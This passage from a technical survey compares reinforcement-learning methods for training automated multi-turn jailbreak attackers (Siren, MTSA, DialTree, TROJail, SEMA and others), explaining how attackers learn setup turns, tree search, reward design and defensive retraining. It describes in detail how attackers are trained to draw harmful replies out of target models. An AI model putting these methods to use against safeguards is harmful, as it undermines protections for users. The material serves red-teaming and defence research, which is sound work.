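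Short horizons are less clearly the cause of repetition. The attacker that Perez and colleagues trained sent only one message, yet it still settled on a single pattern. Rewarding an attacker only for success encourages it to reuse what works, whether the reward comes after one turn or ten. Per-turn selection does add repetition within a conversation, since an attacker that isn't rewarded for preparation may just keep rephrasing its request.

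### Siren

Later papers often group HARM with the methods Siren and MTSA. Xiong and colleagues, for example, describe all three as optimizing one turn at a time. That description fits HARM, but not Siren or MTSA as their developers present them.

In *Siren*, Zhao and Zhang (2025) started with a few hand-written examples of how to split a goal into about three messages. A language model wrote more plans in the same style, and Zhao and Zhang sent the messages to GPT-4o one at a time. An automated judge labelled each reply harmful or harmless. If any reply was harmful, they kept the message that drew it and all the earlier ones, even if their replies were harmless.

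Siren's rule gives setup turns full credit. In the two-path example, if "harmful" means a score above 0.75, the rule keeps both messages on the setup path and neither on the direct path. Its weakness is that a pointless message that happens to come before a harmful reply gets the same credit as a useful one.

After training the attacker to imitate the kept messages, Zhao and Zhang applied Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of outputs to favour one over the other. The preferred output in each pair was a kept message, and a weaker language model wrote the rejected one, so the pairs didn't come from ranking candidates by harm. Training on these pairs probably improved the attacker's messages in general rather than its planning, which came mostly from the original hand-written examples.

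An attacker built on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model reached a 70% success rate against GPT-4o and 88% against Gemini 1.5 Pro, but only 24% against Claude 3.5 Haiku. In a separate test on 50 goals against Qwen2.5-7B, training by imitation alone gave a 58% success rate, DPO alone 48%, and both together 86%.

The size of Siren's lead depends on how success is judged. Using the same Mistral attacker against GPT-4o, Siren succeeded 70% of the time according to a GPT-4 judge, compared with 26% for PAIR, a method that repeatedly rewrites a single prompt. When Zhao and Zhang instead counted any reply without standard refusal phrases as a success, the figures were 90% and 66%, which cut Siren's lead from 44 points to 24. The GPT-4 judge checked for any harmful content without seeing the attack's goal, so it could count a mildly harmful reply as a success even if the reply didn't achieve that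 goal.

### Is MTSA greedy?

Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MTSA*, trained an attacker and its target in alternation, so that each adapted to the other. Their attacker also used DPO. For a preferred message $m^+$ and a rejected message $m^-$ at the same history $h$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(m^+\mid h)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(m^+\mid h)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(m^-\mid h)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(m^-\mid h)}\right).$$

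Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the attacker before the update, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the loss responds to changes from $\pi_{\text{old}}$. Minimising the loss makes $m^+$ more likely relative to $m^-$.

This formula contains no reward, so whether the method is greedy depends on how the developer chooses $m^+$. Guo and colleagues say they choose it by comparing the rewards of the two messages' "ending states". They replace a message partway through a conversation, resample the rest, and compare how the two versions end. A setup message can be chosen this way, so MTSA is not purely greedy.

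Guo and colleagues' procedure is still partly short-sighted because it uses the toxicity of the immediate reply to choose which of the attacker's messages to rewrite. It looks for turns with less toxic replies, which are exactly the turns where setup messages would appear. However, a rewritten message should be accepted only if the new conversation ends better.

The confusion in later papers may come from how the method handles its two models. The target's loss has an explicit future-reward term, which fits the update to the difference between the two final rewards:

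$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}} = \left(\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid h)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid h)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y'\mid h)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y'\mid h)}\right] - \big(R - R'\big)\right)^2,$$

where $y$ and $y'$ are two possible replies, $R$ and $R'$ are the rewards at the end of the conversations that follow them, and $\eta$ sets the size of the update. The attacker's loss has no such term. Future reward reaches the attacker only through the choice of which message to prefer.

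This difference can matter when outcomes are random. Suppose a setup message leads to a final score of 0.8 half the time and 0 otherwise, while a direct request always ends at 0.2. The setup averages 0.4, twice the direct request's score. But if each comparison uses one continuation of each message, the setup wins only half of them, and DPO learns no preference. A loss that used the size of each win or loss would still favour the setup, because it wins by 0.6 and loses by only 0.2.

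After three rounds of training, MTSA's attacker averaged a 63.9% success rate across six targets, up from 58.1% after the first round. The best untrained comparison method averaged 53.4%. Most of the improvement between rounds came against the weaker models. Success against Vicuna-7B rose from 51% to 64%, but success against GPT-4o rose only from 65% to 66.5%, a difference of three goals out of 200.

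Guo and colleagues did not train a version of the attacker on immediate scores alone, so these numbers can't be used to isolate the longer horizon's contribution. Some evidence also suggests that the attacker's horizon remained short in practice. The harmfulness of the target's replies peaked at the third turn and then declined, although training conversations ran for up to five. If the attacker had fully learned to maximise the harmfulness of the last reply, the peak should have come at the end. Guo and colleagues attribute the decline in longer conversations to attack strategies that need to work in the first few turns, and to the model's difficulty planning further ahead.

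The defensive training worked better. Three rounds of it reduced the final attacker's success rate against Zephyr from 74.5% to 23.5%. The rates for two attacks that Zephyr had not trained against also fell, from 43.5% to 12.5% and from 57.5% to 19.5%. Zephyr's scores on general ability tests barely changed.

Xiong and colleagues later reran Siren and MTSA, and *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) reran Siren. Neither Siren nor MTSA is purely greedy, so outperforming them doesn't by itself show that a method outperforms greedy training.

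### Several attacks are not one long attack

In OpenAI's December 2024 paper *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues trained an attacker over five steps, each a new attack on the same goal rather than another turn in a conversation. The attacker saw its earlier attempts and whether they had worked, but the target saw only the current attempt, so earlier attempts could not prepare it for later ones as setup turns would.

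The steps were meant to produce varied attacks. From the second step onward, Beutel and colleagues multiplied the reward for success by a measure of how much the new attack differed from the most similar earlier one. In a version meant to vary style, they first removed the part of each attack's numerical representation that reflected its topic, so that the attacker couldn't earn the reward just by changing the subject. The table shows their results for attacks meant to make GPT-4 Turbo produce unsafe content. Higher diversity scores mean less similar attacks.

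| Attacker | Success rate | Diversity | Style diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Reinforcement learning on success alone | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Single-step, with goal-specific rewards | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Multi-step | 0.86 | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Multi-step, aimed at style | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The attacker in the second row shows the repetition problem again, since it nearly always succeeded by sending nearly the same message. The multi-step versions succeeded somewhat less often, but their messages were much more varied. Results varied considerably between training runs, so the smaller differences in the table may not mean much. The success column measures whether the attacker drew out unsafe content in general, rather than whether it achieved its specific goal. By the goal-specific measure, the single-step attacker succeeded 15% of the time and the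 multi-step attackers 3%.

Beutel and colleagues set the discount factor $\gamma$ to 0, so despite its name the method optimizes each step separately. This is more reasonable here than within a conversation, because separate attacks with a reward for variety resemble the sensor-placement problem. But it ignores the value of information, since a failed attempt gets no credit for revealing something that might make the next one succeed. Beutel and colleagues left planning across attempts to future work.

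## Looking ahead by search and by hierarchy, 2025

Per-turn selection discards setup messages because their scores don't reflect what they make possible later. In 2025, researchers tried two remedies. One trains a separate network to estimate how well a conversation will go from a given point, and the other plays out several continuations from that point to see how well they go.

### Choosing a direction, then writing the message

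Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2025), in *Automatic LLM Red Teaming* (later retitled *There are Levels to It*), use hierarchical reinforcement learning, splitting the attacker into two policies. At each turn, the high-level policy reads the goal and the conversation and picks a "guide", a short instruction about the style and topic of the next message, from a pool of ten templates. The low-level policy then writes the message token by token, based on the guide and the conversation but not the goal. This split helps when rewards come late, because the high-level policy makes one decision per turn instead of one per token, and has few options to choose from.

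The attacker's foresight comes from a value function. Write $h_t$ for the conversation so far, $g_t$ for the guide, $m_t$ for the attacker's message and $y_t$ for the reply. If $R$ is the judge's harm score, the value of choosing a guide is

$$Q(h_t,g_t) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(y_t) - R(m_t) + \gamma V(h_{t+1})\big],$$

where $V(h_{t+1})$ is the value the high-level policy expects from the next turn onward. A network called a critic learns to predict $Q$, using its own current estimate of $V$ on the right-hand side. Once the critic has learned that a certain kind of history tends to end well for the attacker, any message that leads there gets credit immediately. (The paper defines $R$ as the judge's probability of answering "safe", presumably a slip for "unsafe", since the attacker maximises harm.)

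The term $-R(m_t)$ penalises messages that are harmful in themselves. In the two-path example, suppose the judge gives 0.3 to each direct request and to the follow-up message, and 0 to the setup message. The direct path then earns 0 and −0.1, while the setup path earns 0 and 0.5. The setup path now has the higher return at any $\gamma$ above 0, instead of only above 0.5. An attacker trained this way may therefore favour setup messages partly because blatant ones reduce its reward.

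During training, the low-level policy writes several versions of each message and often keeps the one the critic scores highest. This resembles HARM's selection step, but it uses an estimate of long-run value instead of the immediate score.

### Credit within a message

The low-level policy needs a reward for individual tokens. Belaire and colleagues start with a score for the whole message, $G = R(y_t) - R(m_t) + \text{sim}(g_t,m_t)$, where the last term measures how closely the message follows its guide. They then mask parts of the message and see how far $G$ falls. A token's reward is the average fall over a set $\mathcal{M}_\tau$ of masks that include it:

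$$r(\tau) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}_\tau|}\sum_{M\in\mathcal{M}_\tau}\big[G(m_t) - G(m_t \text{ without } M)\big].$$

Each mask removes one or two tokens. Pairs matter because two words can each make the other redundant. Suppose a message has three words, and $G$ falls by 0.6 only if the first two are both missing. Masking one word at a time would give all three a reward of zero. With pairs included, each of the first two words gets 0.2 and the third still gets zero. To limit the number of masks, Belaire and colleagues consider only the tokens that receive the most attention in the judge model.

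However, the target never answers the masked message. The judge rescores the original reply as if it had followed the altered text, so the reward measures how much a word affects the judge's score, which may differ from how much the word influenced the target. The token reward also divides credit only within a message, so the high-level critic must account for later turns.

Belaire and colleagues call a target "myopic" if it sees only the latest message. Their ASR@30 allows 30 steps within a conversation rather than 30 conversations. The table shows success rates on HarmBench goals, in percent, against targets that see the full history. Ferret is an earlier method that rewrites prompts and ranks them with a learned harm score.

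| Attacker | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical, with guides | 97.0 | 89.1 | 43.5 |
| Hierarchical, without guides | 35.0 | 24.5 | 12.5 |
| Ferret | 82.5 | 81.7 | 18.7 |
| HARM | 22.0 | 21.5 | 6.3 |

Most of the gap between the hierarchical attacker and HARM, which trains greedily, disappears without the guides. Removing the guides takes away both the hand-written templates and the policy that chooses among them, so the gap is not clear evidence for foresight. Random guides, or a high-level critic trained with $\gamma = 0$, would separate the two effects, but the paper's ablations include neither. The hierarchical attacker's advantage over Ferret against Llama-3.1-8B is also largely one of speed. After five steps it had succeeded on 62.5% of goals and Ferret on 23.8%, but the gap was much narrower after 30.

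### Growing a tree of conversations

*Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* introduced DialTree, which has a single attacker policy and no critic. For each training goal, it grows a tree of conversations:

1. From each live conversation, the attacker writes several alternative next messages, four in the main experiment, and the target answers them.
2. If the judge scores a reply above 0.5, that branch ends as a success.
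3. The algorithm prunes malformed messages and messages that a classifier considers off-topic. If more than 32 branches remain at that turn, it keeps a random 32.
4. The surviving branches split again, up to a limit of five turns.
5. Each complete path through the tree gets a reward of 1 if any reply on it passed the threshold, and 0 otherwise.
6. GRPO compares up to 32 paths for the same goal and gives every token on a path the same advantage.

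With four messages per branch and no pruning, five turns would produce 1,024 paths.

The reward has the same horizon as it would if the attacker held 32 separate conversations, but the tree adds a controlled comparison. If one of two separate conversations succeeds and the other fails, any difference between them could be responsible. Sibling branches share the same history until they diverge at one message, so a difference in their results must come from that message or what followed it. Averaging over several continuations reduces the influence of what followed.

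Suppose a small tree has a direct opening and a setup opening, each with two follow-ups. Both direct paths fail, while one setup path succeeds and the other fails. The mean reward is 0.25, so the successful path gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failed path gets −0.58. The setup message lies on two paths whose advantages sum to +1.15, while those of the direct opening sum to −1.15. If the setup message had appeared in only one conversation, with the failing follow-up, training would have made the message less likely.

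With enough separate conversations, those errors would average out and training would favour the setup anyway. The tree reduces noise in the signal without changing what counts as a good conversation. HARM also compared siblings, but it scored them by their immediate replies, so its comparisons were controlled but ignored later turns.

### How much of the comparison DialTree uses

In the small tree, both follow-ups to the direct opening get −0.58, even though neither did worse than its sibling. A purely local comparison would give both zero. *LEAF* (2026), a training method for speech models, moves toward local comparison. It groups responses that begin identically and gives each stretch of a response its own advantage, based on the average final reward of the responses that share that stretch. The benefit may be modest, since *AT²PO* (2026), which combines a tree with turn-by-turn credit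 for ordinary agents, improved on the best earlier method by at most 1.84 percentage points on average.

DialTree's uniform credit also broke the attacker's output format. The attacker has to put its private reasoning and its message between format markers. When a conversation fails, the negative advantage makes these markers less likely, even though they did not cause the failure. Without a correction, almost every conversation contained a malformed turn within 40 training steps, and the reward fell to nearly zero. DialTree fixes this by leaving the markers out of the loss when a conversation has a negative advantage.

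They ran most of their ablations on a smaller version, with 200 training goals and two messages per branch. These are average success rates across Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B:

| Version | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Full small version | 76.2 |
| No off-topic pruning | 69.3 |
| No tree (plain GRPO) | 66.3 |
| No format pruning | 65.5 |
| Supervised training only | 53.2 |
| Tree with neither kind of pruning | 51.2 |

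Removing the tree lowered the attacker's score by about 10 points. Keeping the tree but removing both kinds of pruning lowered it by 25, leaving the attacker well below plain GRPO and no better than it was before reinforcement learning. Branching therefore helps only if most of the branches are worth comparing.

Across ten targets, the small version averaged 77% and plain GRPO 69%. It scored higher on nine and tied on Gemini 2.0 Flash. Differences on single targets are less reliable because scores varied between repeated training runs of DialTree, with a standard deviation of 6 points against GPT-4o and 11 against Grok-4. The consistency across targets is better evidence, but a lucky training run could raise all ten scores.

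Wider branching also seems to help. With 500 training goals, moving from two messages per branch to four raised the success rate against Llama-3.1-8B from 68.5% to 81.5%, and against GPT-4o from 51% to 86%. Against Mistral-7B, the rate rose only from 83.5% to 85%.

### Why success slipped at seven turns

The DialTree paper also varied the depth of the tree from one turn to seven. Success rose on all three targets up to five turns, then fell slightly at seven. The rise could mean that the attacker learned to use setup turns, but a deeper tree also gives it more chances to succeed, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of planning.

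The developers attribute the decline to sparse, delayed reward, since the attacker has to learn from a single reward of 0 or 1 for seven messages instead of five. They suggest adding process rewards. Delay is a plausible explanation, but sparsity is less convincing because a success at any turn earns the reward, and two extra turns can only add opportunities to succeed.

Random pruning could also have caused the drop. With two messages per branch, five turns produce $2^5 = 32$ paths, which is the main experiment's limit. If the depth experiment used the same limit, the sixth and seventh turns could each produce 64 branches, and the algorithm would discard half of them at random. Both members of a sibling pair would then survive only about a quarter of the time, so the seven-turn attacker would have had fewer controlled comparisons in the two added turns. The drop was small, so it could also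 be noise.

### Horizon or online training?

In the main experiment, DialTree averaged 85% across ten targets after training against only a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. AutoDAN-Turbo, the best earlier method in the comparison, averaged 59%, and MTSA averaged 57%. The 26-point lead may not come from planning over whole conversations.

But DialTree also trains online, meaning that its attacker learns from new conversations produced by the attacker's latest version. AutoDAN-Turbo doesn't train its attacker's weights, and instead builds a library of strategies that have worked before. MTSA already gives some weight to how conversations end.

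The ablations allow a rough breakdown:

| Stage | Average success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 44 |
| Plain GRPO, 200 goals | 69 |
| Small tree, 200 goals | 77 |
| Wider tree, 500 goals | 85 |

Plain GRPO accounts for 25 of the 41 points gained after supervised training, and it beats AutoDAN-Turbo by about 10 points. The remaining 16 points come from adding the tree, enlarging it, and using more training goals. More goals alone probably didn't help, since increasing them from 200 to 500 lowered success in the small version.

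None of these steps isolates the effect of the reward horizon, since plain GRPO is already online and its reward depends on the whole conversation. The missing control is an online attacker that can hold the same five-turn conversations but is rewarded only for immediate replies. DialTree might beat such an attacker by a wide margin, but these results don't show whether it would.

Evidence from other comparisons is mixed. DialTree's developers also tested Jailbreak-R1, which is trained with GRPO but writes single-message attacks. Its attack success rate averaged 55%, 14 points below that of a conversational attacker trained with plain GRPO. However, the two attackers were trained differently, and the conversational one could also adapt to replies.

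*David vs. Goliath* (2026) reports a closer comparison, using online reinforcement learning to train an attacker against another agent. On very difficult tasks, the attacker's success rate during training peaked at 73.1% with one turn and 77.4% with up to three, so most of its success in that setting didn't require setup turns. The single-turn attacker had a larger token budget, but its prompts became about as short as the multi-turn attacker's. Three turns may also be too few for long setups to help.

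### Breadth without foresight

At test time, DialTree holds one conversation per attempt, without tree search. *Siege* (Zhou and Arel, 2025) instead ran tree search during the attack and reached a 97% success rate against GPT-4. Trying many branches can help even if the attacker cannot tell which are promising.

Jao and Lampinen (2026), in *Value Probes*, tested this directly by looking for 18 unwanted behaviours, including sycophancy, in three sizes of Google's Gemma 3 model. Their attacker was a prompted model with no extra training. At each turn it wrote two possible next messages for each of four conversations, then carried four of the resulting eight conversations forward. The baseline was Petri, a widely used auditing tool in which the attacker decides when to back up and try another branch. Both methods had the same token budget, and the outcome measure was the highest judge score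 in the search, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Choosing the four survivors at random beat Petri by 0.15 to 0.24 on average, depending on model size. Choosing them by their predicted future score added another 0.06 to 0.10. The predictions came from a linear function of the target's internal activations, which Jao and Lampinen trained to estimate

$$V(s) = r(s) + \gamma \max_{s'} V(s'),$$

where $r(s)$ is the judge's score at that point, $s'$ ranges over the continuations tried, and $\gamma = 0.9$. A second version, which averaged over continuations instead of taking the maximum, performed about equally well on the two larger models.

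Most of the improvement therefore came from breadth. The rest may not all be due to foresight, because the experiment compared ranking by predicted future scores with random choice, not with a greedy ranking by current scores, which might have captured some of the same gain.

### Using search to find turns worth defending

Search can also help a developer decide where a target needs more training. Yan, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *MUSE*, used Monte Carlo tree search, which repeatedly plays conversations to the end and uses the results to decide which branch to try next. Unlike DialTree, their method doesn't train the attacker. At history $h$, the search picks the move $a$ with the highest

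$$\frac{W(h,a)}{N(h,a)} + \lambda\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(h)}{N(h,a)}},$$

where $N(h,a)$ counts how often the search has tried the move, $W(h,a)$ counts how many of those conversations succeeded, and $N(h)$ counts all visits to the history. The first term favours moves that have worked, and the second favours moves the search has rarely tried.

This helps with setup turns that fail at first. Suppose a direct opening has succeeded in 2 of 10 tries and a setup opening in 0 of 2. With $\lambda = 1$, the direct opening scores 0.70 and the setup opening scores 1.11, so the search goes back to the setup opening despite its worse record. DialTree has no such rule for choosing which messages to explore.

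After every turn, Yan and colleagues also ask the target the original harmful question in the context of the conversation so far, without adding this exchange to the conversation. In the two-path example, the reply to the setup message scores 0, but a check immediately afterwards could score 0.8. Even a greedy attacker would choose the setup message if its reward came from this check. The check shows a delayed effect immediately, but it requires an extra reply from the target at each turn.

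For the defence, Yan and colleagues collected the final turns of successful attacks, along with intermediate turns that led to success in a high share of simulated conversations. They paired the target's reply at each of these turns with a safer rewrite and trained the target on the pairs with DPO. The table compares attack success rates on HarmBench for this method and ordinary DPO. ActorAttack is an earlier multi-turn attack.

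| Target and attack | Before training (%) | Ordinary DPO (%) | MUSE's defence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, MUSE's attack | 36.0 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, ActorAttack | 14.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MUSE's attack | 78.5 | 54.5 | 47.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ActorAttack | 57.0 | 38.5 | 14.5 |

On Llama, ordinary DPO accounted for nearly all of the improvement. The intermediate turns mattered more on Qwen, especially against ActorAttack, even though Yan and colleagues had generated the training conversations with Llama. Later projects have used the same kind of search for other systems, including *LLaVAShield* (2025) for models that handle images and text, and *COMPASS* (2026) for search agents.

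A defence that intervenes early in a conversation may make the target model refuse harmless requests, because a setup turn can look like an ordinary question. MUSE's defence barely changed scores on mathematics and knowledge tests, but it lowered Llama-3-8B's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversational quality, from 7.14 to 6.71. None of the four helpfulness benchmarks directly measures how often a model refuses safe requests, which was a problem for Zephyr after training on HARM's data.

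## Rewarding the end of the conversation, December 2025 to February 2026

In December 2025, Xiong and colleagues released TROJail, first under the name RL-MTJail. They called greedy, per-turn optimization "inherently myopic" because it gives almost no reward for a harmless-looking early message, even when the whole attack depends on it. They based their attacker's main reward on the last reply of the conversation. Two months later, in *SEMA* (2026), Feng, Liu and colleagues used the same kind of reward for an attacker that never reads the target's replies. Comparing the two helps separate the effect of the reward horizon from the effects of adaptation and the training algorithm.

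### One score for the whole conversation

TROJail's attacker is a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that reads each reply before writing its next message. For a conversation $\tau$ about goal $x$, the outcome reward is

$$r_o(\tau) = r(x, y_{|\tau|}),$$

where $r$ is the judge's harm score and $y_{|\tau|}$ is the last reply. The conversation stops at the first success or after five turns. GRPO then turns this reward into updates to the attacker.

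A setup message now gets credit for the success it leads to, but the training signal is sparse. If every final reply in a group scores 0, the attacker learns nothing from that group, even if one conversation nearly succeeded at turn three. When a conversation does succeed, its useful and pointless messages still get equal credit.

TROJail's update also works against long setups because it averages the training objective over the turns in each conversation. A message in a five-turn success therefore gets two-fifths of the weight of a message in a two-turn success with the same advantage.

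### What inserted messages did to the ending

Xiong and colleagues wanted a signal for intermediate turns, so they ran the insertion experiment mentioned earlier. They made two altered copies of each of 50 existing attack conversations, one with an extra message at the start and one with it at the midpoint. They then replayed the copies against Llama-3.1-8B, leaving the attacker's other messages unchanged.

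The extra messages came from separate conversations produced by ActorAttack. The researchers had sorted them by the replies they originally drew into six levels, five for increasing harm scores from 0 to 0.9 and a sixth for messages the target had refused. Inserting messages that had drawn moderately harmful replies raised the average final score, while inserting refused messages lowered it.

This is better evidence than a comparison of successful and failed attacks, because the researchers changed one message and kept the rest of the script fixed. However, the sixth level consists of refused messages, regardless of how harmful they are. The drop therefore shows only that an early refusal hurts the rest of the attack, not that a very harmful message does.

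The fixed script also prevented recovery after a refusal. A live attacker could back off or change the subject, but the replayed one kept following the script. The experiment probably overstates the damage to an adaptive attacker and estimates it more accurately for an open-loop one.

A second pattern, based on observation alone, is that the target's replies moved steadily closer in meaning to the goal in Siren's successful conversations but not in its failed ones. This could partly be an effect of success, since a target that is already cooperating will tend to stay on topic.

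### Two rewards for intermediate turns

TROJail turns these two patterns into process rewards:

$$r_1(t) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the target refuses} \\ r(x,y_t) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad r_2(t) = \frac{t}{|\tau|}\,\text{sim}(x,y_t).$$

The similarity term measures how close the reply is in meaning to the goal, and the factor $t/|\tau|$ gives later turns more weight.

Xiong and colleagues call the first reward "over-harm penalization", but it contains no separate penalty. A refusal earns zero, and any other reply earns its ordinary harm score, which is the same score that greedy methods use. TROJail avoids being greedy through the way it adds these scores up. It combines the two rewards into $r_h = r_1 + r_2$, standardises them using the mean $\mu_h$ and standard deviation $\sigma_h$ over all turns in the group, and credits each message with everything from its own turn onward:

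$$A_t = A^{o} + 0.1\sum_{s=t}^{|\tau|}\frac{r_h(s)-\mu_h}{\sigma_h},$$

where $A^{o}$ is the advantage from the final reply.

The group from the first section has three conversations on the direct path and one on the setup path. With only the first process reward, the setup message's own standardised score is −1.34, so a greedy update would make the message less likely. Adding the follow-up's score of +2.39 brings the setup message's total to +1.05, so the process reward now pushes in the same direction as the outcome reward. The process reward can also provide a signal when every final reply in a group scores zero, provided that the earlier replies differ.

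Neither process reward has the potential-difference form that Ng, Harada and Russell proved safe, so adding them can change which policy is best. For example, an attacker could collect relevance reward by keeping the target on topic without getting a harmful reply. The small weight of 0.1 limits this risk but doesn't remove it.

### Where the process rewards helped

The main comparison covers three benchmarks and four open target models with 7 to 9 billion parameters each. The figures below are average ASR@3. X-Teaming coordinates several prompted models without training any of them.

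| Attacker | Average ASR@3 (%) |
|---|---|
| Siren | 47.14 |
| MTSA | 67.31 |
| X-Teaming | 73.06 |
| GRPO, final reply only | 81.43 |
| GRPO with a learned process reward | 83.68 |
| TROJail | 86.23 |

The last three attackers differ mainly in their process rewards, so the differences in their results are fairly easy to interpret. TROJail's hand-designed rewards added 4.8 points to final-reply GRPO. The learned version, which infers turn-level rewards from final outcomes, added 2.3 points.

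Most of TROJail's 4.8-point gain came from one target, Gemma-2-9B. Averaged over the three benchmarks, success against Gemma rose from 65.39% to 77.75%, and success against Mistral-7B rose from 89.0% to 94.3%. Success rose by only 1.4 points against Llama-3.1-8B and 0.2 against Qwen2.5-7B. (The learned process reward lowered success against Llama from 79.2% to 71.1%.) Repeated training runs of DialTree differed by more than the gains against Llama and Qwen, so TROJail's process rewards may have done nothing for those two targets.

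Xiong and colleagues tested the two components separately on Gemma, the target with the most to gain:

| Reward | Average ASR@3 on Gemma-2-9B (%) |
|---|---|
| Final reply only | 65.39 |
| Final reply and relevance | 70.43 |
| Final reply and harm score without refusals | 75.50 |
| All three | 77.75 |

The harm score of each reply made the larger contribution. Per-turn scores therefore seem to be useful training data as long as earlier messages also get credit for them. This fits the first section's distinction between rewarding every turn and cutting off the return after the current turn.

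### Familiar targets and a familiar judge

TROJail's average of 86.23% comes from four separately trained attackers, each tested on the target it had trained against. When Xiong and colleagues tested each attacker on the other three targets, the average fell to about 73.9%. X-Teaming, which had no training against any target, averaged 73.1%. The attacker trained against Gemma averaged 84.6% on unfamiliar targets, while the one trained against Mistral averaged only 55.9%.

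The same classifier supplied both the training reward and the reported scores, so TROJail could have learned to exploit its errors. To check, the researchers rescored attacks on Llama-3.1-8B with other judges. With GPT-5.1 as judge, TROJail succeeded on 82.5% of HarmBench goals and MTSA on 57.5%, compared with 84.5% and 63.5% under the original classifier. TROJail's lead therefore doesn't seem to come from exploiting the original classifier's errors.

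Training with a worse judge was much more damaging. TROJail's success on the same goals fell from 84.5% to 38.5% when ShieldGemma-2B supplied the reward, so a long horizon evidently can't make up for a poor reward. Xiong and colleagues write that TROJail still outperforms Siren and MTSA with weaker reward models, but 38.5% is far below MTSA's 63.5%.

### Why the comparison doesn't isolate the horizon

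Final-reply GRPO beat MTSA by 14 points and Siren by 34. Xiong and colleagues take this as evidence that optimizing whole trajectories is "fundamentally more effective" than optimizing turns, but the methods differ in more than their horizons. Siren and MTSA rely on DPO, whereas GRPO keeps generating new conversations with the current attacker and uses the size of each score.

Siren and MTSA are also not purely greedy, and an appendix to the TROJail paper describes MTSA as optimizing for future rewards. The results omit HARM, which is greedy. Like DialTree, TROJail lacks a control in which the same GRPO attacker is rewarded only for immediate replies.

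The paper's indirect evidence of planning has a simpler explanation too. TROJail took more turns to succeed on harder goals, which Xiong and colleagues interpret as adapting its effort to the difficulty. But an attacker with no plan would show the same pattern. With a 50% chance of success on every turn, its successes within five turns would come at turn 1.8 on average, compared with turn 2.8 if the chance were 10%.

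### Writing every message in advance

SEMA's attacker sees only the goal and writes a numbered list of up to seven messages. During training, a simulator sends these messages to a target one by one, and a language model scores the last reply.

Feng and colleagues chose this open-loop design mainly to make exploration easier. An adaptive attacker has to learn what to send after each possible reply, while an open-loop attacker only has to find a good sequence of messages.

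Suppose the attacker can choose from four messages at each of three turns, and the target has three possible replies. An open-loop attacker has $4^3 = 64$ possible plans. An adaptive attacker makes one decision at the start, one for each of the three possible first replies, and one for each of the nine possible pairs of replies. This count includes only the target's replies because each strategy already determines the attacker's own earlier messages. With 13 decisions and four options for each, there are $4^{13}$, or about 67 million, adaptive strategies.

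The real saving is much smaller than these numbers suggest, because a language model can treat similar replies alike instead of learning a separate response to each one, and the target still has to answer every message during training. But the attacker can write many complete plans in a batch without waiting for replies, and it doesn't have to learn how to respond to them.

Open-loop planning also simplifies the decision process from the first section. The whole plan becomes a single action with a single reward, so the attacker has no later decisions to value. However, GRPO still gives every message in the plan the same advantage.

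An open-loop attacker can't recover when a setup fails, which lowered the expected final score from 0.55 to 0.40 in the first section's example of an unreliable setup. It can still be the better choice if an adaptive attacker is too hard to train, much as PA-AD outperformed a more general adversary in Atari.

### Keeping the attack on its goal

A conversation can also fail by drifting, when the target never refuses but its answers move from the original goal to something harmless or irrelevant. Feng and colleagues argue that adaptive attackers are especially prone to this, because a polite deflection by the target influences the attacker's next message, which invites another harmless answer. A fixed plan can't drift this way, although it can still aim at the wrong goal from the start.

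SEMA's reward addresses that second problem. The scoring model rates the last reply from 0 to 1 on how well it matches the original goal, how risky its content is, and how detailed it is. The reward is

$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{alignment}\times(\text{risk}+\text{detail}),$$

plus a format reward of 1 if the attacker numbers its messages correctly and 0 if it doesn't.

Multiplying by the alignment score matters because a response can otherwise score well on detail alone. Suppose the goal is to get help with a crime, and the target instead explains the legal consequences thoroughly. With scores of 0.1 for alignment, 0.1 for risk and 0.9 for detail, the formula gives 0.05, compared with 0.5 without the alignment factor.

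An ablation with a smaller attacker supports this design. Removing alignment from the reward lowered average success across three targets from 67.5% to 50.4%, even though the targets refused less often. In a more extreme version, Feng and colleagues rewarded the attacker only for avoiding refusals. It learned to ask harmless questions, which the targets never refused, so no attack succeeded.

TROJail's relevance reward addresses the same problem by favouring replies close to the goal at every turn, whereas SEMA checks only the last reply. Unlike SEMA's reward, it therefore penalises an apparently unrelated opening, even when the attack needs one. But it also provides information about drift before the conversation ends.

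### The same horizon with different algorithms

The most useful comparison for the horizon question is between SEMA and two of its variants. Both variants start from the same base attacker, write whole conversations in advance and learn from how they score. One imitates the successful plans, much like rejection sampling applied to whole conversations. The other uses DPO to prefer successful plans over unsuccessful ones. The table shows average ASR@1 across Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini.

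| Training method | AdvBench (%) | HarmBench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating successful plans | 31.0 | 24.6 |
| DPO on successful and failed plans | 23.3 | 26.8 |
| SEMA's reinforcement learning | 80.1 | 75.0 |

On AdvBench, SEMA beat the better variant by 49 points. A longer horizon can't explain this gap, because all three methods judge the whole conversation.

SEMA probably does better because it learns from more informative and more recent data. The imitation variant discards failures and treats a marginal success like a complete one. DPO uses failures but ignores how good each success was. Both variants collect new plans in only three rounds, while SEMA samples new ones throughout training and compares 28 graded plans for each goal. The experiment doesn't show which of these differences matters most.

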